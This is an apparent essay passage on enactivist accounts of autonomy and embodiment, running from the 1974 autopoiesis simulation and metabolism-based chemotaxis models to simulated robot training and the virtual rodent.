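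To test whether the pattern depended on both components, Froese and Di Paolo recorded one component's movements during a successful trial, then restarted the trial from the same conditions and played the recording back to the other. The live component met the recording a few times, but they soon passed each other and moved off in opposite directions. The recording repeated the original movements but could not respond to the live component. So each component's oscillation depends on the interaction, which consists of both components' oscillations.

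Froese and Di Paolo checked this pattern against several definitions of autonomy.

| Requirement | Does the pattern meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The processes depend on one another for their existence (Varela) | Yes, as a first approximation | Neither component oscillates alone, although the networks exist whatever happens |
| The processes form a unity that one can recognise in their domain (Varela) | No | The line contains nothing else for the pair to interact with or stand apart from |
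| The system's behaviour helps to maintain it (Barandiaran and Moreno) | No | Travelling along the line makes no difference to whether the pattern lasts |
| The system manages matter and energy so as to build itself (Moreno's group) | No | The model contains no matter or energy |

They conclude that the model falls short of constitutive autonomy, and they propose adding other objects that the pair would have to deal with to stay together. The Artificial Life conference rejected their paper, and they issued it as a research report at Sussex. Their negative result is still useful because it shows how hard it is to make what a pattern does in its world affect whether it survives. It is fairly easy by comparison to evolve a pattern that would stop if its parts stopped responding to each other, which gives the pattern a kind of precariousness that the light-seeking robots lack.

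### Steering by metabolism

Other researchers began with the living cell, where self-maintenance and behaviour are connected from the start. Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki simulated a cell that makes its own membrane out of material around it. The membrane kept breaking and mending, more often on the side facing away from the richer supply, so the cell crept towards the material even though it had no rule for finding food. Froese and Ziemke call this a minimal model of how a system's goals can be its own.

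A bacterium doesn't normally move in this way, since it has receptors for sugar and a motor to swim with. Since the work of Julius Adler in the 1960s, biologists have mostly assumed that the steering works independently of metabolism, so that the receptors affect the motor whether or not the cell is making any use of the sugar. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, report that every existing simulation made this assumption, although recent experiments had found many bacteria whose steering does depend on their metabolism. ("Chemotaxis" means movement guided by chemicals.)

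They simulated a protocell, a much simplified cell, that steers by the condition of its own metabolism. Roughly, it keeps swimming in the same direction while its metabolism is doing well and changes direction when it is not. It does not need a separate receptor for each food. It can move towards anything its metabolism can use, including a substance it has never met, and away from anything that slows its metabolism.

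The protocell design avoids a problem with the light-seeking robots. Their neurons could return to an acceptable range while the robot was nowhere near a light, because the range had no necessary connection with success. In the protocell, the same process guides the swimming and keeps the cell going, so it can't succeed while the cell starves. The modellers still wrote the chemical reactions and the rule that connects them to the swimming.

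Egbert and colleagues offer the model as a proof of concept about bacteria. They claim that even the simplest metabolism can sustain steering of varying sophistication, and that the model suggests mechanisms for things biologists have observed. These claims concern what real cells could be doing, and they would hold even if the simulated cell had no interests.

Steering by metabolism also has drawbacks. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared simulated bacteria that responded only to their environment with bacteria that responded only to their metabolism, and found situations in which each kind failed to do what would have kept it alive. A cell that responds only to an outside chemical may stay near it when it needs something else, and a cell that responds only to its metabolism can't react to a danger until the danger has begun to harm it. The real bacteria *Escherichia coli*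 and *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* appear to use both methods, and Egbert showed that a simple switch can be enough to combine them.

The comparison slightly complicates the enactivist view. A sensor that responds to something outside the cell, regardless of the cell's current needs, looks like the fixed, designer-made rules that enactivists criticize in robots. Yet it can help a bacterium by giving warning of changes in its surroundings.

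### Habits that keep themselves going

Each repetition of a habit makes the next one more likely, and a habit that nobody exercises tends to fade, much as a path across a field grows over when people stop walking on it. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits might therefore be autonomous identities in their own right, at a higher level than the organism's self-production.

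Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, turned the idea of a self-sustaining habit into a robot controller. As the robot moves, the controller lays down markers, each storing a combination of sensor readings and motor settings along with how that combination was changing. When the robot comes close to the same combination again, the nearby markers push its motors to do what they did before. A marker strengthens when the robot returns to its combination and weakens when the robot stays away, so a pattern of behaviour survives only if it keeps bringing the robot back to the combinations that produce it.

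The controller receives no task or score. Egbert and Barandiaran use it to argue against the common view in psychology that a habit is just a high probability of giving a certain response to a certain stimulus. They claim that habits share properties with self-maintaining biological processes and exist among other habits that influence them. They offer this as a theory of habit, which the robot illustrates.

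In a later study of how sensors shape habits, *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, a robot with visual sensors settled into several distinct routines. In one, it moved around its surroundings in loops with squarish corners, and it returned to this routine briefly three times near the end of the run. The researchers found the routines by looking for markers that the robot visited repeatedly, then picking out the patterns by hand. The researchers had not asked for loops, so this is a better example than Beer's agent of behaviour whose standard doesn't come from the designer. It is less clear what purpose, if any, the loops serve. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* addresses this problem with a new controller of the same family. It treats the habit as a basic unit of the sensorimotor side of cognition, much as the self-producing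 cell is the basic unit of life.

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, want more from these models than their makers did. They aim for an artificial agent whose needs, values and goals originate in the agent itself. They start from Froese and Ziemke's two principles but acknowledge that building an agent that physically produces itself has proved difficult. They therefore adopt an alternative first proposed by Di Paolo, in which a robot's patterns of sensing and moving organise themselves into a self-sustaining network. They call this sensorimotor autonomy and hold that it could ground values and goals in much the same way as biological autonomy does in living things. By their account, such an agent might have a point of view, whereas the earlier models only helped to explain what a point of view is.

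Kiverstein and colleagues hope to describe such agents with the free energy principle, a mathematical framework in which organisms keep themselves in the states they expect to be in by minimising a quantity called free energy. But the framework also fits a pair of swinging pendulums, which nobody considers agents. In response, they distinguish systems that merely fit the description from systems that select actions according to the free energy they expect in the future. Their example of the second kind is a simulated bacterium that learns to steer by chemicals. Other critics argue that the mathematics leaves out an organism's history, or that it assumes a symmetry between agent and environment that real agents break. Kiverstein and colleagues think it is too early to give up, but as far as they know, nobody has yet built the formal models their proposal needs.

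Even if someone builds them, it is not obvious whose values they would contain. Cigarettes help to sustain a smoker's habit, but this doesn't make them good for the smoker. In the same way, a robot's loops could help to keep a habit going without mattering to the robot, which would survive the end of the habit as easily as it survives a flat battery. Kiverstein and colleagues would reply that an agent is partly made up of its regular patterns of behaviour, so it can't be wholly indifferent to losing them. That is plausible for a person, but a person also has a body to keep alive, and their habits can be judged by what they do to it. In a robot without a metabolism, the network of habits would have to be the whole agent.

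## Whether a simulated organism is an organism, the dispute from 1974 to 2022

Enactivists had struggled to build a robot that forms its own identity, because a designer always decides first what counts as the robot. A much older program avoids this difficulty. In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) described a simulated cell that forms from loose parts and then repairs itself, which they wrote to illustrate their theory that living things are systems that produce themselves. Philosophers and biologists still disagree about whether such a simulation could be an organism or could only represent one. If a pattern in a computer can be an organism, then software can have a body in the enactivists' sense, and its survival can be at stake.

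### A cell on a grid

The program's world is a rectangular grid. At the start, one or more squares hold a catalyst, and substrate, the raw material, fills the rest. The pieces move at random to neighbouring squares, and three things can happen to them:

1. Two adjacent pieces of substrate next to a catalyst can combine into one link. This leaves a hole, which more substrate can fill.
2. Neighbouring links can bond. No link can have more than two bonds, so the links form unbranched chains, and a chain can close on itself.
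3. At every step, each link has the same small chance of breaking down into substrate.

Bonded links stay where they are. Substrate can pass through a chain, but catalysts and free links can't.

When a chain of links closes around a catalyst, substrate drifts in and the catalyst turns it into new links, which can't get out. If a link in the chain breaks down, one of the trapped links may reach the gap and bond there, so the chain is a membrane that keeps in the links that can repair it.

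A closed chain needs about ten links to have any space inside it. If each link has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down at each step, the chance that at least one of the ten breaks is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10 per cent. A membrane of twenty links would break nearly twice as often, which limits how large a cell can grow. Varela and his colleagues found that no cell was viable unless each link's chance of breaking down was below about 1 per cent per step.

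They held that the grid cell is autopoietic, because its processes produce parts that take part in those processes and set the cell apart as a unit in its own space. They wrote that if someone froze the program while the chain was closed, only a crystal would remain, because the parts would keep their positions but no longer produce anything. They also held that the same organisation can exist in quite different components, so molecules are not essential to it.

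The programmer does not specify where a membrane should form or which links belong to it. In this respect the cell does better than Beer's circle catcher, whose body he fixed before evolution began.

### The missing rule

More than twenty years later, the engineer Barry McMullin tried to re-create the program from its published description. In *Computational Autopoiesis* (McMullin 1997), he reported significant discrepancies between the algorithm and the results published with it. In unpublished FORTRAN code for an early version, he found an interaction that every description of the model had left out. He then wrote a new program that kept only the original algorithm's general scheme of reactions.

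McMullin and Varela (1997) call the missing interaction chain-based bond inhibition and judge it critical to the result. Von Kamp (2002), in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, explains that it prevents two links from bonding if either is next to a link that already has two bonds. Without this rule, the free links inside a membrane tend to bond with one another. Once bonded, they stop moving and can't reach a gap.

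The episode shows that the 1974 description was inadequate, which is a serious fault in an article meant to demonstrate an organisation at work, but it doesn't show that the organisation was absent. A sceptic could take it as a sign that the cell holds together only because a programmer arranged for it to. But real membranes also depend on very particular facts, such as one end of a lipid molecule attracting water and the other repelling it.

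Von Kamp raised the more damaging doubt that nothing in the cell produces the catalyst. The 1974 article's six-point test for autopoiesis allows such a component if it is a permanent and necessary part of producing the others. Von Kamp thinks this exception contradicts the circular production central to the definition, and concludes that the original cell is not autopoietic. The cells in von Kamp's extended version of the program can reproduce, and von Kamp considers them autopoietic but not alive.

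### Storms, inert parts and metabolism

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. He was arguing against the idea that running the right program is enough for understanding, but his remark applies equally to the cell simulated on a grid. The computer stores an array of symbols and changes them according to rules, but it contains no physical membrane enclosing a fluid.

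Maturana and Varela, who helped create the simulated cell, held that autopoiesis makes a system alive only when it occurs in physical space. According to the philosopher Margaret Boden, they did not regard simulations of this kind as real life. Boden's *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998) also argues that adding detail to a simulation would not make it alive. The creatures in the 1996 computer game *Creatures* have a simulated biochemistry of 255 chemicals, but she points out that it contains no actual glucose.

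Alvaro Moreno, Arantza Etxeberria and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo, whose argument Froese and Di Paolo summarise, object that simulations lack the active parts that chemistry starts with. Molecules react because of their own structure, so their combinations can give rise to new kinds of activity. The parts of a simulation are inert and do only what a program makes them do. Moreno and his colleagues infer that the design supplied from outside must always be more complex than whatever the simulated system achieves for itself.

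Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, fault Maturana and Varela for defining autonomy without reference to matter and energy. A whirlpool lasts only while matter and energy flow through it, and so does a bacterium, which also controls part of that flow through its membrane. Barandiaran and Moreno call such a system thermodynamically "hungry". The grid cell illustrates the omission, because its links break down into substrate and its catalyst turns the substrate back into links in an endless cycle that needs no fuel. A real catalyst could not sustain this cycle, because it only speeds up reactions that could happen without it.

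A programmer could correct this by adding simulated fuel, but the objection to inert parts would still apply. That objection seems to me only half right. The cell did need more design than its creators reported, but the rules are still few, and none mentions a cell. Real molecules also get their properties from physical laws they did not make. The objection is stronger on energy, because the computer does real physical work but would do much the same work if the membrane had dissolved, and the cell neither collects nor directs that energy.

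Boden makes a similar point by distinguishing three senses of "metabolism". In the weakest, it means depending on energy, and the grid cell qualifies because it vanishes when the computer loses power. In a stronger sense, it means having one's own supply of energy to power behaviour. The mechanical "tortoises" that Grey Walter built around 1950 qualify because they went back to recharge their batteries. Yoshida and colleagues' starving animal does not, because its nutrient levels only represent such a supply. In the strongest sense, which Boden thinks is the usual one in biology, it means using energy to build and maintain the body. Neither the tortoises nor the grid cell does this.

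Boden argues that the only reason to drop metabolism from the criteria for life is a prior belief that life is abstract, which begs the question. But her strongest sense of metabolism requires interlocking *biochemical* processes, so it excludes virtual life by definition. Her best defence is that metabolism explains how living bodies come to exist and persist. That is a good reason to keep the criterion in biology, but it doesn't show that minds need metabolism. Boden rejects Maturana and Varela's claim that all living things are cognitive, so she can't directly infer from something's not being alive that it has no mind.

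Evan Thompson gives the fullest statement of the enactivist position in *Mind in Life* (2007), which Villalobos and Ward's *Living Systems* (2015) examines closely. Thompson uses "autonomy" in two senses. In the first, a system is autonomous if it determines its own behaviour, unlike a cash machine, which people control from outside. In the second, the usual enactive sense, a system is autonomous if its processes form a closed loop and constitute a unit "in whatever domain they exist", a phrase he takes from Varela. He claims that such a loop brings about a self and a world that has significance for it.

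The grid cell fits one of these two senses better than the other. Its processes form something close to a closed loop in their own domain, but it exists in a machine that people designed and control. If closure alone produces a self, the grid cell should have one, which few enactivists would accept. If closure produces a self only in living matter, then matter contributes something that the account of closure leaves out. In a related objection, Villalobos and Ward argue that circular organisation does not justify talk of purposes and values, pointing out that nobody thinks a candle flame burns wax to preserve itself.

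### Organisation and digital objects

Christopher Langton, who helped found the field of artificial life, called life "a property of the organization of matter", not of the matter itself. In 1986 he set the field the goal of creating life in another medium, ideally a virtual one. Boden, who quotes him, notes that many of his colleagues disagreed. "Strong" artificial life is the claim that a purely virtual creature could be alive. Its defenders say this would not be life without matter, since computers are material and need energy.

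The botanist Tom Ray's program Tierra is a better example than the grid cell. Its creatures are strings of computer code that copy themselves and compete for memory. Some lose the instructions for copying and use those of other strings, as parasites do. When a string copies itself, there really are two strings, and the second takes up memory that others can't use. The strings don't stand for molecules or animals. Ray warned against forcing the digital medium into an "un-natural" imitation of organic life, and the grid cell comes close to that because its pieces stand for molecules.

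Searle's simulated storm wets nobody because wetting takes water. But a simulated pocket calculator really adds, and a program that plays chess against itself really produces a winner, because anything that follows the right pattern adds or wins. Whether a simulated cell is alive depends on whether life is more like adding or more like wetting. Searle's analogy assumes that life is more like wetting, and Langton's slogan assumes that it is more like adding, so neither can settle the question.

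In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues more carefully that virtual objects are real digital objects, made of computer processes that have effects of their own. The membrane on the grid meets this standard, because when a catalyst would otherwise move onto a square that holds a bonded link, the stored record of that link makes the program leave the catalyst where it is. This answers von Kamp's argument that the simulated cells are not alive because their pieces exist only in the interpretation of human observers. People chose the name "links", but the catalyst would stay inside the membrane even if nobody looked at the printout.

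However, Chalmers distinguishes being real from being a genuine example of a kind. He holds that a virtual calculator is a real calculator, while a virtual kitten is a real digital object but not a real kitten. His argument therefore shows that the grid cell exists and can stop existing, but not that it is alive, so its "virtual death" may not be a death.

### What would die

If something on the grid can die, it can't be the program. The program is a set of rules that stays the same whether a membrane forms or dissolves, and it can run on a hundred machines at once. The computer is a poor candidate too. It can break, but a ruptured membrane does it no harm, so it is in the same position as Jonas's torpedo. (Proposals for hardware that would not outlast its program would change this.)

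The remaining candidate is the pattern of links around a catalyst. A pattern can reasonably be treated as an individual. Beer (2004), in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life*, analysed in the same terms a "glider", a small shape that travels across a grid as stationary squares turn on and off. The cell formed by the links ceases to exist if its repairs fail, so it is precarious in a way that the network controlling the starving animal was not.

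Deciding when the simulated cell has ceased to exist is harder. Maturana and Varela regard even a temporary loss of autopoiesis as death, so on their view pausing the program kills the cell, and restarting it creates a new one in the same state. A strict reader might also conclude that the cell dies whenever a link breaks and returns to life when another fills the gap. Boden argues that a frozen spore with no metabolism is not dead if its metabolism could restart, and by that standard a paused cell is only dormant. But someone who had saved a copy could also bring back a simulated cell that had dissolved completely, which nobody can do for a bacterium. This makes the loss less final, although the cell could do nothing to ensure that a copy existed.

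The 1974 cell's membrane also can't move, and the cell relies on random drift for repairs even when it is close to falling apart. It would therefore lack Froese and Ziemke's adaptivity even if it had their constitutive autonomy, and no state short of destruction would be worse for it than another. It can hardly be said to act, so it doesn't meet the demand for stakes. Ikegami and Suzuki's creeping cell, a descendant of the 1974 model, does move towards the material it needs.

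### Whether meaning can make a difference

Froese and Taguchi (2019), in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, raise a problem that would remain even if a simulated cell were alive. They agree with other enactivists that things have meaning for living beings because those beings are precarious. But they argue that enactivists have not explained how meaning as such could affect what an agent does. If life and mind are physically deterministic, each state determines the next, and meaning as such has no effect.

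The grid cell illustrates the argument. Every later state follows from the starting arrangement, the rules and the program's list of random numbers, so someone could predict each repair without mentioning that repairs are good for the cell. If physics is deterministic, the same is true of a bacterium swimming towards sugar, so the argument gives no reason to rank real cells above simulated ones. Froese and Taguchi direct the argument at enactivism as a whole. To answer it, they revise the concept of nature so that physical indeterminacy characterises living things at the scale of whole organisms.

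The argument is weaker than it looks, because facts about a whole system can explain things even when every step is determined. The catalyst stays where it is because a closed membrane surrounds it. This explanation holds for countless arrangements of links. We can also infer from it what would have happened if the membrane had been open, which we cannot infer from the rule that blocks a particular move on a particular square. If sugar's meaning for a bacterium is its role in keeping the bacterium going, meaning can make a difference in the same way. Froese and Taguchi want meaning to have an influence of its own, beyond that of the organisation, but it is unclear why anyone who identifies meaning with a feature of the organisation should want this too.

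Indeterminacy would not supply that influence either. If the grid program used radioactive decays in place of its list of random numbers, the cell's future would be open, but gaps in the membrane would matter no more to the cell than before. Froese and Taguchi could reply that indeterminacy only makes it possible for meaning to have an influence. Meaning would then have to affect which of the possible outcomes occurs. If it did so without changing their probabilities, it is hard to see what difference it would make. If it did change them, molecules inside organisms should depart from the statistical laws they obey elsewhere, and biologists have found no sign of that.

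## Bodies trained in physics simulators, 1994 to 2026

Beer gave his circle-catching agent a round body and evolved only the network inside it. Karl Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) showed simulated creatures whose bodies had evolved along with their controllers. Each creature is a set of rigid blocks connected by joints. Its genes form a graph in which each node specifies a block, the joint that attaches it and the small circuit that drives it. A node can refer to itself, so one mutation can add a row of segments, each with its own copy of the circuit.

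Sims's program simulated each creature for about ten seconds and scored how fast it swam or walked, how high it jumped or how well it followed a light. In a typical population of 300, the best fifth survived to breed. After 50 to 100 generations, some creatures swam like snakes, and others hobbled or crawled like inchworms. Sims did not design these movements, but he chose how to score them, and he had to stop tall creatures from gaining speed by falling over.

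Sims's creatures existed only in simulation. He suggested limiting the search to bodies that people could build, hoping the best ones would also work as real robots. Later engineers mostly started with an existing robot and trained a simulated copy of it.

### How a simulator moves a body

A modern physics simulator stores the position and velocity of every joint and updates them in small steps of time. At each step it finds which parts of the body touch something, works out the forces at those contacts and computes the new motion, roughly as follows:

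$$v' = v + \Delta t\, M^{-1}\big(\tau + f + J^{\top}\lambda\big), \qquad q' = q + \Delta t\, v'$$

Here $q$ and $v$ are the joint positions and velocities, $\tau$ is the motor torque, and $f$ covers gravity and the forces from the body's own motion. $M$ describes how the body's mass resists acceleration, $\lambda$ is the contact forces, and $J^{\top}$ converts those into effects on the joints.

The contact forces are the hard part. If $\varphi$ is the gap between a foot and the ground, the forces should satisfy

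$$\varphi \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_n \ge 0, \qquad \varphi\,\lambda_n = 0, \qquad \lVert \lambda_t \rVert \le \mu\,\lambda_n$$

A simulated foot should not sink into the ground, and the ground should push but not pull, and only when the two touch. The sideways friction $\lambda_t$ should not exceed a fixed fraction $\mu$ of the pressing force $\lambda_n$. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for training robot hands, explains how physics engines fall short of these conditions. In many engines, any approach speed left after a time step makes the bodies overlap, so 0.1 metres per second over a step of 0.005 seconds puts the foot half a millimetre into the floor. MuJoCo and some other engines treat contacts as slightly soft, so how far a loaded fingertip sinks depends on the stiffness chosen for the simulation.

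These errors matter less for legs than for hands. A walking robot has a few contacts at a time, with ground far heavier than itself. A hand holds a light object at many points, all close to slipping, which makes the equations much harder to solve. In one comparison that Abuelsamen describes, the longest time step at which a simulated hand could keep hold of an object differed between engines by a factor of 500. (The people who ran it had written MuJoCo, which came out best.)

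### Four thousand robots at once

Reinforcement learning needs a great deal of practice, and simulators used to be slow. *Isaac Lab* (2025) traces the speedup to Isaac Gym, a 2021 NVIDIA system that ran the physics and the learning on a single graphics processor and cut training from days to hours. Abuelsamen gives the example of training a robot hand to turn a cube, which once took 30 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors. Isaac Gym did it in under an hour on one graphics processor.

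In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, by simulating 4,096 copies of it at once in Isaac Gym. Fifty times per simulated second, each copy's policy receives the body's velocity, the direction of gravity, the joints' positions and velocities, its last action and the height of the ground at 108 nearby points. It outputs a target position for every joint. A model of the motors converts the targets into torques, and the simulator advances the simulation by four steps of 0.005 seconds.

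After 24 decisions by each copy, the learning algorithm has 98,304 samples. It makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, then collects new samples with the adjusted policy. Rudin and colleagues repeated this 1,500 times, producing about 34 days of simulated walking in less than twenty minutes.

The reward had nine terms, which mainly favoured following a commanded speed and penalised high torques, jerky movement and collisions. A copy that walked off its patch of ground moved to a harder one, and a copy that covered less than half the required distance went back to an easier one. Stair height increased with difficulty from 5 to 20 centimetres.

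In simulation, the finished policy climbed 20-centimetre steps nearly every time. Rudin and colleagues then ran it on the real ANYmal without further training, and the robot walked up and down stairs. It was less reliable than in simulation because the height map it built from its laser scanner was far from perfect, and they limited its commanded speed to 0.6 metres per second. They gave no success rate for the real robot, so the experiment doesn't show how well the policy transferred.

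### Domain randomisation and a Rubik's cube

Rudin and colleagues had prepared the policy for the real world by giving each simulated robot a different ground friction, adding noise to its sensor readings and shoving it every ten seconds. This is domain randomisation, which works on the same principle as Jakobi's minimal simulations. Tobin, Fong and colleagues had applied it to vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a network only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world "may appear to the model as just another ...".

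Suppose $\lambda$ now stands for a list of the simulator's adjustable quantities, such as friction, masses and delays, and $P$ is the distribution from which the program draws them. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(t)\Big]$$

which is the expected reward averaged over all the simulated worlds. The policy doesn't know which world it is in. It needs either one way of acting that works in all of them, or a memory from which it can infer how the current world behaves. As *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains, engineers usually calibrate the simulator against the real system first, so that the random variations cover it.

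Choosing the ranges by hand is laborious, so OpenAI automated it for *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Training began in a single simulated world based on measurements of the real hand. The program then repeatedly picked one quantity, set it to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. The researchers simulated the cube as 26 pieces and matched it only roughly to a real one.

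The network handled the cube, and the researchers supplied the moves. A full test required 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube, which is as hard as solving a badly scrambled one. The researchers tested each policy ten times on the real hand.

| Policy | How the system sensed the angles of the faces | Average moves before the trial ended | Trials that got through half the moves | Trials that got through all of them |
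|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks of training | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy's 20 per cent is two trials out of ten. By the Wilson formula, a standard method that Abuelsamen recommends for such small samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 51 per cent. The hand also kept going when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe. None of these disturbances had featured in training, but the researchers did not measure how much they reduced the hand's performance.

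Like Jakobi's networks, the ANYmal and Rubik's cube policies worked in the real world without having trained in it. But both policies' training used real-world data, because engineers measured the noise in ANYmal's sensors and tuned the simulated fingers to match recordings of real ones. Someone who insists on contact with the real world could say that the engineers had that contact on the policies' behalf. The engineers also decided which quantities to vary, and automatic randomisation set only how far they varied.

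### What still fails to transfer

Scores in simulation are a poor guide to performance on the real robot. OpenAI also trained its hand to turn a plain block to a series of positions, up to 50 in a row. A policy trained with manually set ranges averaged 42.5 positions in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. A policy trained for the same time with automatically set ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. Simulation can also underestimate performance. Abuelsamen cites a robot arm that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts at a task and 47 of 50 real ones.

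Skills may not even transfer from one year's robot to the next. An earlier OpenAI policy had averaged 18.8 block positions but reached only 4.0 when the team ran it again, presumably because the hand and its surroundings had changed.

More recent hardware results are better, but two-handed work remains difficult. In 2025 Lin and colleagues trained a robot in simulation to pass objects from one hand to the other, and it succeeded in 52.5 per cent of real attempts. They also trained policies in simulators matched to the robot with varying accuracy. The policy from the closest match grasped an object in 8 of 10 real attempts, and the policy from the worst match in none. Abuelsamen found no other study of robot hands that links measured simulator error to success on the robot. Researchers more often name a likely cause of failure, such as flexible plastic parts or a faulty thumb, without testing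 it.

*Booster Gym* (2025), a framework for training humanoids to walk, is designed to work around the limits of PhysX, the physics engine in Isaac Gym. PhysX estimates contact forces less accurately than some other engines and can't represent linkages that form a closed loop.

Many researchers have turned to human demonstrations, usually given by a person operating the robot remotely. In 2023, 13 of the new methods in Abuelsamen's survey trained in simulation and 4 learned from demonstrations. In 2025, 22 of 34 used demonstrations, as did 8 of the 13 from the part of 2026 that the survey covers. One such system, which had touch sensors in its fingertips, passed a slippery object between its hands in ten out of ten attempts, though in a different test from Lin's. If this trend continues, robot hands will get more of their skill from the real world, through people who already know how to handle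 objects.

### A virtual rat

Neuroscientists have used simulated bodies to study what a brain has to work out to move a real one. For *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues filmed rats moving freely in a round arena while electrodes recorded neurons in the motor cortex or the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. They recorded 607 hours in total, from three animals per region. They then fitted the rats' postures to a skeleton simulated in MuJoCo, with 38 controllable joints.

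A neural network received the current state of this skeleton and the real rat's movements over the next fraction of a second, and produced a torque for each joint. It earned a higher reward when the skeleton matched the rat's movements more closely. After training on 847 five-second clips, the network could imitate movements that were not in those clips, including walking, rearing and grooming. To do this, it had to learn an inverse dynamics model, which calculates the torques needed to move a body from its current posture to the desired next one. Those torques depend on the body's weight, on friction and on how swinging one limb pulls on the others.

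Aldarondo and colleagues then tried to predict how often each real neuron fired in successive 20-millisecond intervals. They made some predictions from features of the rat's movement, such as joint angles, speeds and forces, and others from the activity of the artificial network as it imitated the same movement. The network's activity gave better predictions than any of the movement features, in both brain regions and for most of the neurons they could classify, even though the simulated rat's movements differed slightly from the real ones. Posture was the best predictor among the movement features.

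Aldarondo and colleagues compared the network with one kind of movement feature at a time, and they accept that some combination of features should predict the neurons equally well. In effect, the network computes such a combination, which it learned by being trained to move a body.

To test whether the body's physics mattered, the researchers trained networks on bodies with half to twice the normal mass, and on bodies with unusually heavy or light heads. Many of these networks predicted the rats' neural activity less well, but they also often imitated the rats less well. Across all the networks in the study, better imitators tended to resemble the brain more closely, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of having the wrong body from the effect of imitating poorly.

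The study is still good evidence that a body that exists only in software can contribute something to a controller. The simulated rat's weight and inertia affect the network in ways that help predict what happens in a real rat's brain. This fits Clark's view that a body matters because of the role it plays. But the simulated rat contributed nothing to deciding what to do, because the network followed the real rat's movements.

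Realistic movement alone proves much less. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) used the wiring diagram of a worm's 302 neurons as the brain of a simulated fly. They assigned signals from the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a separate network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into torques for the fly's legs. The training used software from *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which extends the virtual rodent's method to other animals. The simulated fly walked like a real one, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless and argue that randomly connected neurons would have worked just as well. The virtual rodent is better supported because Aldarondo and colleagues compared it with brain recordings that were not used to train it.

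### Embodied AI without hardware

Around 2019 the phrase "embodied AI" came to cover agents that nobody intended to build as physical robots. One reason was Habitat, a platform from Facebook's AI laboratory that places agents inside three-dimensional scans of real buildings. In its best-known task, an agent starts at a random spot and must reach a point that it knows only by direction and distance. It sees through a simulated camera and can move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees or stop. Its body is a cylinder that can't pass through walls.

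Habitat's designers contrasted these agents with programs that learn from fixed collections of images, where nothing the program does affects the next image. A Habitat agent has to move to see more of its surroundings. In this usage, "embodied" means little more than that an agent's actions affect what it observes. The scanned buildings let every laboratory run the same test without risking damage to a robot.

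Roboticists often use the word "embodied" more strictly. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey*, describe embodied intelligence as perceiving, reasoning and acting in the physical world, and treat simulators as places where robots prepare to do so. By that definition, an agent in the Habitat simulator is not embodied, however well it navigates.

### Whether a virtual body is enough

Some criteria for embodiment require only a demanding form of coupling between a system's outputs and its inputs. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed properties that, according to various scientific theories, would be evidence of consciousness in an AI system. Their embodiment indicator requires a system to model how its outputs systematically affect its inputs, and to use that model in perception or control. This does not rule out a simulated body, and one of their case studies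 was an earlier version of the virtual rodent.

OpenAI's controller for the robot hand is a plausible candidate for meeting the indicator. In simulation, its first flip of the cube was the slowest, and later flips settled at about four seconds each, roughly 1.6 seconds faster than the first. The researchers think the network uses its memory to learn how this particular hand and cube respond to its actions, which is close to what the indicator describes. The case for the ANYmal policy is weaker because it has no memory beyond its last action.

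Meeting the indicator is some evidence of consciousness only if the theory behind it is right. In *Embodiment without Body*, Ma distinguishes functional from phenomenal body ownership. A system has functional ownership if it can tell its body from its surroundings, use it to reach goals, adapt when the body is damaged and perhaps protect it. It has phenomenal ownership if it feels that the body is its own. Ma argues that a virtual body could support functional ownership if the system had a model of the world and a model of itself, but admits that getting from there to the feeling remains a major problem.

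The argument relies on treating a body as an interface, a boundary across which a system and its surroundings affect each other. Ma's main evidence is the rubber-hand illusion, in which a person may come to feel that a visible rubber hand is theirs when an experimenter strokes it in sync with their own hidden hand. Other experiments have produced a similar feeling about a virtual arm. This shows that the sense of ownership can extend beyond flesh. But everyone who has felt the illusion already had a living body, so the experiments can't show that a system could have this sense without one.

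An enactivist could accept that a simulated body is an interface and object to it for that reason. An interface joins two things that can exist without it. Brunton and colleagues could attach a worm's wiring to a fly's legs because neither depended on the other, and Rudin and colleagues could retrain for a smaller robot after changing a few settings. On the enactive view, a living body produces and maintains the system that acts, so there is no separate agent to connect to it.

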